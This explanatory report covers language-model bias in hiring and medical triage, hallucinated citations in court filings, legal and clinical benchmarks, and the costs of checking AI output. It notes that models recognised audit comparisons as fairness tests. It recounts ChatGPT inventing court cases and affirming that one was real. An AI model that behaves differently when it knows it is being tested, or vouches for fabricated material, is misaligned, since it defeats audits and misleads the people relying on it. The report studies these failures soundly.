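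When the CV listed no work experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates fell by nearly half, and the disability penalty nearly doubled. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about their group. A firm that hires school leavers or new graduates should therefore audit its model on CVs without work experience.

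### Why disability is different

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully public. They examined 110,295 post-training examples about safety. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8%, and race in 5.1%. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race.

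They also measured how changing one label altered the internal signal that leads the model to choose a candidate. In Olmo 3's final layer, post-training shifted this signal in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones. Averaged across layers, the shift was also least favourable to disabled candidates in a smaller Olmo model and a large Qwen model.

This evidence is consistent with the idea that models learn less about treating disabled people fairly because fewer training examples cover it, but does not prove it, because the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data. The internal measurements show how the bias arises within the model, but not which examples caused it.

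### Comparison with human employers, and what counts as fair

Wang and colleagues compared their results with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

| Comparison | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | +4% | +13% |
| Black against White | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | −41% | −6% |

(The 9% for race differs slightly from the 8% above because the researchers averaged the models in a different way.)

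The comparison is rough because employers could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Human discrimination also varies, and in a large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses. Still, the models' disability penalty is much smaller than the human penalty in either benchmark that Wang and colleagues considered.

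Gao and colleagues consider neither direction of bias fair, because a tool that consistently prefers either group fails to treat people equally.

A small advantage for Black applicants is a poor remedy for discrimination elsewhere because the model applies it whether or not there is any discrimination to correct. A model that favours Black applicants by 9% would do so even at a firm whose managers treat everyone equally. If it drew up a shortlist for managers who give Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, the combined ratio would be 1.09 × 0.68, or about 0.74, so the model would offset only a small part of the managers' bias.

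Equal treatment is also an incomplete standard for disability. Wang and colleagues note that US disability law requires reasonable accommodation, such as adapted equipment, not just identical treatment. A model could score disabled applicants the same as everyone else and still penalise a career gap caused by an employer's failure to make adjustments.

### When every employer's model makes the same mistake

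Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, all three models reject about 8 people (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the models make identical errors, all three reject the same 200 people. Each employer would measure a 20% error rate in both cases, so it couldn't detect the difference by auditing only its own model.

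*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether post-training makes models' biases more alike. It compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models from different developers, with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In each test, a model chose between two short applicant profiles for a vacancy. The researchers changed one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45.

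An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% among base models to 17.3% among post-trained ones. For comparison, ten models that each decided independently by coin toss would exclude about 1% of applicants, and ten identical models would exclude about half.

Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which may be what employers want. The study had no independent measure of who deserved an interview, so the 17.3% includes an unknown number of reasonable rejections. The differences between groups are a better sign of bias, because every group had the same qualifications. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

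Post-training lowered older applicants' chances of selection by an additional 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, the increase in age bias appeared during fine-tuning on examples, not in the later stages of post-training. The average changes for race and gender were smaller, at only 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants and 1.1 points in favour of female applicants. These averages depended heavily on a few unusual models, and without two of them the change for race was close to zero.

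The exclusion rate also depends on the task. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% for base models and around half for post-trained ones. The 17.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many people AI shuts out of the labour market. To reduce the risk, an employer could have a person review a random sample of rejected applications. Switching to another vendor may help less than expected, since the models in this study came from ten different developers.

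### Why the studies disagree

Some careful audits find almost no bias by race or gender. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The profiles they compared differed only in name, and they chose their main test in advance. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any group effect. The test used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it might have missed biases that appear with other profiles.

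One likely reason for the disagreement is differences in how the model learns a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or direct statement, then asked three models for health, salary and legal advice. When asked to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement but only 9% to 36% of the time from names. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of the signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit using only one signal would have got the usual direction of the gap wrong about a third of the time.

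This could explain why Wang and colleagues, who stated each person's group, found larger effects than most audits based on names. Their result is most relevant to application systems that give the model applicants' answers from equality questionnaires. Removing those answers first is an easy safeguard, although names and other clues may remain.

Stating a person's group doesn't always help them, however. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to match two writers with jobs and other choices. Describing one of them as a dialect writer produced more bias than showing text in that dialect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job adverts with assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered six models' scores for women, the opposite of the usual recent tilt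 in women's favour.

All these hiring studies are simulations. Real applications are longer, recruiters may overrule the model, and applicants decide where to apply. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models described obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time without being given that option. When the researchers disguised the comparison, this fell to 2%, and the rankings still showed no clear racial gap. Recognising the test therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of a clear gap, but a firm should still use realistic files in its own audit.

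### Model size

The effect of model size is less clear than that of post-training because few studies isolate size. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured Black names by 3 points and the 70-billion-parameter model showed no clear gap, but the two also came from different releases. Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern of bias in models from 3 to 235 billion parameters. Their matched pairs keep size constant, so they are better evidence about post-training than any comparison of a small model with a large one.

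Larger models may show more bias when they compare groups directly. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlated the number of parameters with the size of the gap between groups on five tests, for gender, race and religion. When models compared groups side by side, all 15 correlations were positive and nine were statistically significant. When they judged each group separately, only one was significant and several were negative. The models came from different families, so something other than size could explain the results. A firm that moves to a larger model should still repeat its audit, especially if the model ranks applicants against each other.

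### Clinical recommendations

In medicine, the results depend on which patient details the researchers change. In 2025 Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social details. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Nothing in the clinical facts or guidelines justified these differences.

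A model can harm a group of patients by recommending more care for them, because an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient and an unneeded psychiatric referral can delay the right diagnosis.

Recent models show less bias in pain treatment than earlier ones. Pain treatment is a demanding test because doctors themselves treat groups differently. In one emergency department study, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain. Early research also found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 newer models, some at several settings, on 56 cases, varying the patient's race and sex by stating them or changing the name. None of 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The few differences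 within single models favoured Black patients.

The study could rule out differences between patient groups of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but its first part, which tested four models, could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. A hospital that switches models could therefore change pain treatment for every patient without introducing any bias between groups.

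These findings can both be right, because Omar and colleagues tested a wider range of social details and decisions. Young and Matthews cite another emergency triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A clinic that tests only the effects of race and sex could miss such changes. Repeating each test unchanged is as important here as in a hiring audit, because Young and Matthews also cite work in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the input stayed the same.

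## What has happened in legal and clinical work

Lawyers and clinicians have used language models on real cases and patients for more than three years, and use has grown in both professions despite the models' errors. Courts still find invented cases in filings, though the number seems to have peaked, and recent rulings also deal with filings that misdescribe real cases. In studies of AI-drafted medical notes, important omissions were more common than important inventions.

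### Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, Mata's lawyers at first stood by them.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" "Existing law" refers to the rule that a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Appeals courts now quote Castel's line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

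### How many cases there have been

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of such decisions in April 2025. By late December 2025 it contained 712, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About two thirds of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

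The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. If the four figures for 2026, which add up to 1,390, cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, which would mean Charlotin found about 230 of the older ones later. He will probably find more from recent months too. But the fourth quarter was heading for only about 200 cases, so late additions would have to be very large to cancel the decline.

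None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Suppose litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 100,000 in the next, and courts find invented material in 100 of the first group and 500 of the second. The number of briefs found to contain invented material would rise fivefold, even though their share fell from 1% to 0.5%. Use has certainly grown. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while the number of cases fell, the error rate probably fell too.

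The database also covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an allegation alone is not enough. It therefore misses false citations that nobody checked and those in cases that settled before a ruling. Judges may also write about the problem less often once it stops being new, which would lower the count even if filings did not improve.

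Charlotin started the project to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. He concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That seems fair for court filings as a whole, but it is little guide to the risk in any one AI-written brief.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Three matters from 2026 show how the errors and the penalties have changed since Mata.

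In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), which arose from a dispute over a city fireworks show, the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs. Some of the cited cases did not exist. Others were real but did not contain the quoted words or did not discuss the point they were cited for. The judges did not count typing errors and sloppy citations, which would have made the list much longer.

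The court asked the two lawyers whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused to answer and called the court's order void. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The judges never formally found that AI was the source, and did not need to, because in their view a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from.

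The second matter involved a more careful firm, Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware. In January 2026 one of its lawyers filed a brief in a dispute over advance payment of legal fees. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the businesses they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

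The other side pointed out the errors five days later. The lawyer filed a correction the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks from the false statements. He also complained that the other side should have spoken to him before going to the court. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this complaint in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations.

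According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. He later accepted full responsibility, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. The court did not penalize the firm because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, although these measures had not stopped the false statements from reaching the court.

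On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a brief that cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones. When a federal court asked for copies of the invented cases, the lawyer submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The Supreme Court was also punishing other serious failings, including neglect of clients, so it is unclear what penalty the four fake cases alone would have brought.

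Penalties for AI citation errors now vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in a federal court in Delaware. Gardiner Roberts' *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties* describes a case that ended in dismissal and about $100,000 in penalties. After the hallucinated cases were discovered, a lawyer in that case removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place.

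How a lawyer reacts when a false citation is discovered seems to matter a great deal. The Delaware lawyer eventually apologised and paid a sixth of what each of the Tennessee lawyers was fined, though the cases differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But once an opponent has found one false citation, the sensible response is to open every decision the brief cites.

Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. This would catch most invented cases, but *Perconti* would pass. Hicks sets out which check catches which mistake:

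| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The risk of hallucination is highest when a lawyer wants support for a weak point. In a footnote, the Sixth Circuit quotes an earlier ruling's observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority supports what the user asks for. This is the false-premise problem described earlier.

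### Tests of legal research

Controlled tests can provide an error rate, which court decisions can't. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Large Legal Fictions*. They asked general chatbots, which had no documents to consult, specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion or whether two cases agreed. The models hallucinated on at least 58% of the questions, and the weakest, Meta's Llama 2, did so on 88%. They did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower court cases, as one would expect if models are worst at facts that few texts repeat.

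Legal publishers then offered research tools that used retrieval, and some advertised them as free of hallucinated citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in 2024. The researchers wrote roughly 200 legal questions in advance, including some with false premises and some about recently changed law. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support its claim.

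The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without retrieval did so on 43%, so retrieval helped, but much less than advertised. The researchers also asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but one tool accepted the premise that she had dissented.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains that tools with retrieval can still make errors. In law, the search is especially likely to return the wrong documents, because a decision can closely match the question but come from the wrong state or no longer be good law.

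UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still repeats the 17% to 33% range in the present tense. The vendors have changed their products since 2024, so it is better to treat the range as a historical result than as an estimate for current tools.

### Harvey's legal benchmark

The best-known recent tests measure whole pieces of legal work instead of single answers. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, created a set of tasks in which a model receives a client's documents and must produce something a lawyer could review. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, based on a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model must read eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The grading sheet has 57 criteria, covering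 nine legal issues planted in the documents.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas. Three models from different developers act as judges. Work passes only if it meets every criterion, and the score is the average share of judges that pass it. Version 1.1 also checks the work for hallucinations by comparing it with the documents supplied. Work that contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, scores zero even if it meets every criterion. Minor errors do not affect the score.

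Artificial Analysis added the check because Harvey had found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a main reason lawyers preferred one output to another. The table shows five of the results as of early December 2026.

| Model | Tasks passed, with no material hallucination | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
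| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

OpenAI's legal product, the top scorer, met 94% of the criteria but passed only about a fifth of the tasks, mostly because passing a task requires meeting every criterion. A model with a 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet all 57 in the acquisition example only about 4% of the time.

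Hallucination explains few of the leading model's failures. The model averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its work can contain one, yet it fails almost 80% of the tasks. It fails mostly because its work does not meet some other criterion, such as covering a particular issue. A lawyer who checked only whether the statements in its memos were true would therefore overlook most of its failures.

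Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, by contrast, met more of the criteria than any other model in the table but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A reviewer might well prefer its thorough memos at first, then lose the benefit of that thoroughness to the work of finding the false statements.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed-book test of expert facts described earlier but comes last in this table, so a law firm should not pick a model based on a general ranking.

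The results also depend on how the test is run. Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's tasks with different software and two older judge models. In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 27.1% of tasks passed and 96.3% of criteria met, while GPT-6.2 Astra passes 16.3% of tasks. The two sets of scores are not comparable, but in both, the best models meet well over 90% of the criteria and complete fewer than a third of the tasks. Without scores for human lawyers on the same tasks, neither result shows whether a junior lawyer would do better.

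Harvey has also tested AI-written court briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A brief can have these problems even when every case it cites is real.

### Where clinicians use language models

Clinicians mainly use these models to write visit notes, summarise records and answer questions. The model works from different material in each task, so different errors matter.

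| Use | What the model works from | Errors that could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | A recording of the consultation | Leaving out an allergy; recording an examination that never took place |
| Record summary | Earlier notes, letters and test results | Omitting a diagnosis; listing a stopped medicine as current |
| Answer to a clinician | A question, often with web search | Giving a wrong dose; citing a guideline for advice it does not contain |

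An AI scribe, a tool that writes notes on patient visits, works in two stages. Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a language model turns the text into a note. Either stage can introduce false content. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. A language model can summarise such a transcript accurately and still produce a false note.

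### Errors in visit notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the second stage in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Several of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. The team used 18 combinations of prompts and methods to generate 450 notes from consultation transcripts, and clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. The team counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

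| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | about 19 | about 64 |

The omission rate is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. By count, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. However, a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major.

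A rate of 1.47% is also less safe than it sounds, because it is measured per sentence. Notes had about 29 sentences on average, which works out to about four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would each day sign notes containing about eight such sentences if nobody corrected them.

These averages cover all the combinations, including some early attempts. By improving the prompts and workflow, the researchers reduced the rate of major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. That comparison is encouraging but weak, because studies count errors in different ways.

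Clinicians who use scribes with real patients report similar problems. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two commercial scribes or to work as usual. Doctors who used the scribes said that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild patient safety event. These reports leave out any errors the doctors did not notice.

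### Summaries compared with doctors' own

*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries with ones that doctors wrote about the same patients. The study used 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. For each stay, a model wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary, which the patient's next doctor reads to learn what happened. Reviewing doctors then assessed both versions without knowing which was which.

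The reviewers rated the model's and the doctors' summaries about the same in overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the doctors' summaries.

Individual errors were about equally harmful in the model's and the doctors' summaries, but the model made more of them. Its summaries as a whole therefore had a higher average harm score, 0.84 compared with 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both scores are low. A hospital could reasonably accept this difference if a doctor corrects the draft, but should be much more reluctant if the draft goes straight into the record. A standard of zero errors would be unrealistic for either, since the doctors themselves averaged 1.8 errors.

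Asgari and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 generation, which developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may well make fewer errors. The finding that omissions are the larger problem may still hold for them, because a shorter note has to leave something out and the model must predict what the next doctor will need.

### Answers to clinicians' questions

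A model that advises a clinician can also build on an error already in the record. In a 2025 study separate from the one on patients' social details, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A prompt that warned them about possible inaccuracies reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The researchers designed the cases to mislead, so these rates do not apply to ordinary questions. But real records also contain mistakes, which could include sentences that an AI scribe invented at an earlier visit.

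AI advice can still help when the clinician decides first. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used software that read their notes during the visit and raised an alert only if it detected a possible mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

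The results call for some caution because OpenAI, whose model the software used, took part in the study. The percentages are also relative reductions, so many errors remained. Even so, the study is better evidence of benefit than an exam score, because it involved clinicians treating real patients. A false alert takes some of the clinician's time and attention, but it doesn't mislead later readers the way a false statement in a signed note can.

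### How checking differs between the two professions

Court decisions are public, so anyone can look up a citation in a filing, and an opponent has a strong reason to do so. The Delaware lawyer's opponents reported the false citations in five days, and the city of Cleveland reported the Ohio lawyer's in about two weeks. Some courts make the lawyer at fault pay for this work. The Oregon Court of Appeals awarded just over $8,000 to a party that had to respond to a defective brief (Barago, 2026, *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*).

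This protection covers only part of legal work. Nobody on the other side reads a private letter of advice, and an opponent in a negotiation may not want to correct a mistake that favours them. Charlotin's database includes neither advice letters nor negotiation documents. A firm should therefore not take a clean record in court as evidence that its other AI-assisted work is accurate.

No opposing party checks a visit note. The clinician who signs it has the advantage of having been in the room, but has to check the draft against memory, often at the end of a busy day. If the scribe service deletes the recording, nobody can use it later to check what the patient said. Patients can sometimes read their own notes and may spot a wrong medicine or an examination that never happened. They are less likely to notice that a symptom is missing if they did not understand its importance.

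Record summaries are easier to check in principle because the original documents still exist, but reading them all would take the time that the summary was meant to save. A more realistic check is to have the software link each statement to its source, which helps the clinician find false statements, and to compare the summary's medicines, allergies and diagnoses with the lists in the record, which helps find omissions.

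Lawyers also face consequences sooner than clinicians do. A judge can fine a lawyer within months and publish the reasons. An allergy left out of an AI-drafted note may do no harm for years, and when it does, the next clinician may never trace the harm to the note. The lack of a medical equivalent to Charlotin's long list of cases is therefore weak evidence that medicine has had fewer failures.

### Whether adoption slowed

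Neither profession seems to have used AI less after the errors became known. In law, the survey of summer associates showed use rising in a year when courts issued hundreds of decisions about invented material. Hicks also cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. Law schools have been more hesitant, and Berkeley's now bars AI for most coursework.

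The American Medical Association found that 66% of the US doctors it surveyed used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. That figure includes tools other than language models, and it predates most of the clinical studies described here.

These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they can't show whether professionals trust it with riskier work. A lawyer who asks a model to tidy an email counts the same as one who has it draft an appeal. Adoption might also have grown faster without the bad publicity. Still, the errors have not persuaded most professionals to stop using AI. The Delaware court likewise called AI a powerful aid to legal practice and objected only that nobody had verified the output.

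## What errors and checking cost, and how far they limit economic use

Lawyers and doctors adopted AI tools while the tools' mistakes were in the news. Adopting the tools makes economic sense if they save more time than errors and checking take up. A firm can estimate this for a single task with a few numbers.

### The break-even for one task

Suppose a surveyor takes 60 minutes to write a short report by hand. A model drafts it in 5 minutes, and the surveyor checks the draft in 15. One draft in ten contains an error. The check catches 80% of these errors, and each takes 20 minutes to fix. The expected time is

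T = D + K + e × r × F + e × (1 − r) × L

where D is the drafting time, K the checking time, e the share of drafts with an error, r the share of errors the check catches, F the time to fix one and L the cost of a missed error, converted into minutes of work. With these invented figures,

T = 5 + 15 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.2 × L = 21.6 + 0.02 × L

The model saves time only if T is below 60 minutes, so the loss from a missed error must be less than 1,920 minutes (32 hours), or £3,200 at £100 an hour. Many mistakes cost less than this, but a wrong break date that commits a client to another £50,000 of rent is equivalent to losing 500 hours. A 2% chance of that mistake adds 10 hours to the expected loss on every report.

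This calculation overstates the surveyor's accuracy by assuming that reports written without the model never contain mistakes. Doctors' own discharge summaries averaged 1.8 errors each in the comparison described earlier. If 1% of the surveyor's own reports also went out with an error that took up as much time, the break-even would rise to 64 hours. If 2% did, the model would save time however many hours each error took up.

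The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

| Case | Expected time, before missed errors | Drafts with a missed error | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 21.6 minutes | 2% | 32 hours |
| Half as many drafts contain an error | 20.8 minutes | 1% | 65 hours |
| Checking takes 5 minutes and catches as much | 11.6 minutes | 2% | 40 hours |
| Checking takes 5 minutes but catches only half | 11.0 minutes | 5% | 16 hours |
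| Checking takes 45 minutes | 51.6 minutes | 2% | 7 hours |
| Nobody checks | 5.0 minutes | 10% | 9 hours |

Halving the error rate saves less than a minute of the surveyor's time, while cutting the check from 15 minutes to 5 saves ten. But halving the error rate also halves the number of missed errors, so it becomes the better improvement once a missed error loses the firm more than about 15 hours. Below that, the firm gains more from making checks quicker, for example by having the software link each statement to the clause it came from.

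A slow check can remove most of the benefit of even a perfect model. If the surveyor can't trust a draft without a 45-minute check, a model that never made a mistake would still save only 10 minutes. Some checks are this slow. The annotators who checked research citations for Fan and colleagues took about five minutes per claim, so checking a memo with 12 cited claims would take the whole hour.

Checking isn't always worthwhile, either. In the starting example, checking and correcting a draft takes 16.6 minutes and reduces the share of drafts with missed errors from 10% to 2%, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error would cause a loss equal to more than about three and a half hours of work. The surveyor should therefore send the draft unchecked if the loss would be smaller than that, check it if the loss would be up to 32 hours, and write the report without the model if the loss would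 be larger still, provided that reports written that way are more accurate.

The catch rate is the least certain of these numbers, so a firm should measure it with planted errors before relying on the result.

### Tasks with many steps

Some work consists of a chain of steps, each of which depends on the last. A model might find the leases in a data room, extract the rents, convert them to annual figures, fill in a spreadsheet and draft a letter from it. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task correctly

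0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. To finish 99% of tasks without an error, the model would need to get about 99.95% of steps right.

If software or a person caught and corrected 80% of the errors at each step in the chain, the share of correct tasks would rise from 82% to 96%. But checking all 20 steps at one minute each would take 20 minutes, so it may be better to check only the steps that many later ones depend on, such as the list of leases.

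Errors are rarely independent in practice. In 20-step tasks with 99% reliability per step, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 80%, if no task contained two errors, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few tasks. A model may also detect and correct its own mistakes.

Models do not always fail more often on longer jobs. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, on which human evaluators compare a model's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken the professional many hours as on short ones. Current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time a job takes a person is therefore a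 poor guide to how many chances a model has to go wrong. The 82% figure is best read as a warning about long chains of steps that nobody checks.

The best models can already do some multi-step office work reliably. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, found that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agent jobs when a job counted only if the whole task was right. If each job had 20 steps, the model would have needed to get about 99.93% of steps right. It also invented answers to 0.7% of questions whose answers were not in the supplied documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

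### How much time people save after corrections

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day, and on average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

The work that remained was harder to speed up. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as experiments and validation. Hall (2026) draws the same contrast between desk work and laboratory work in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

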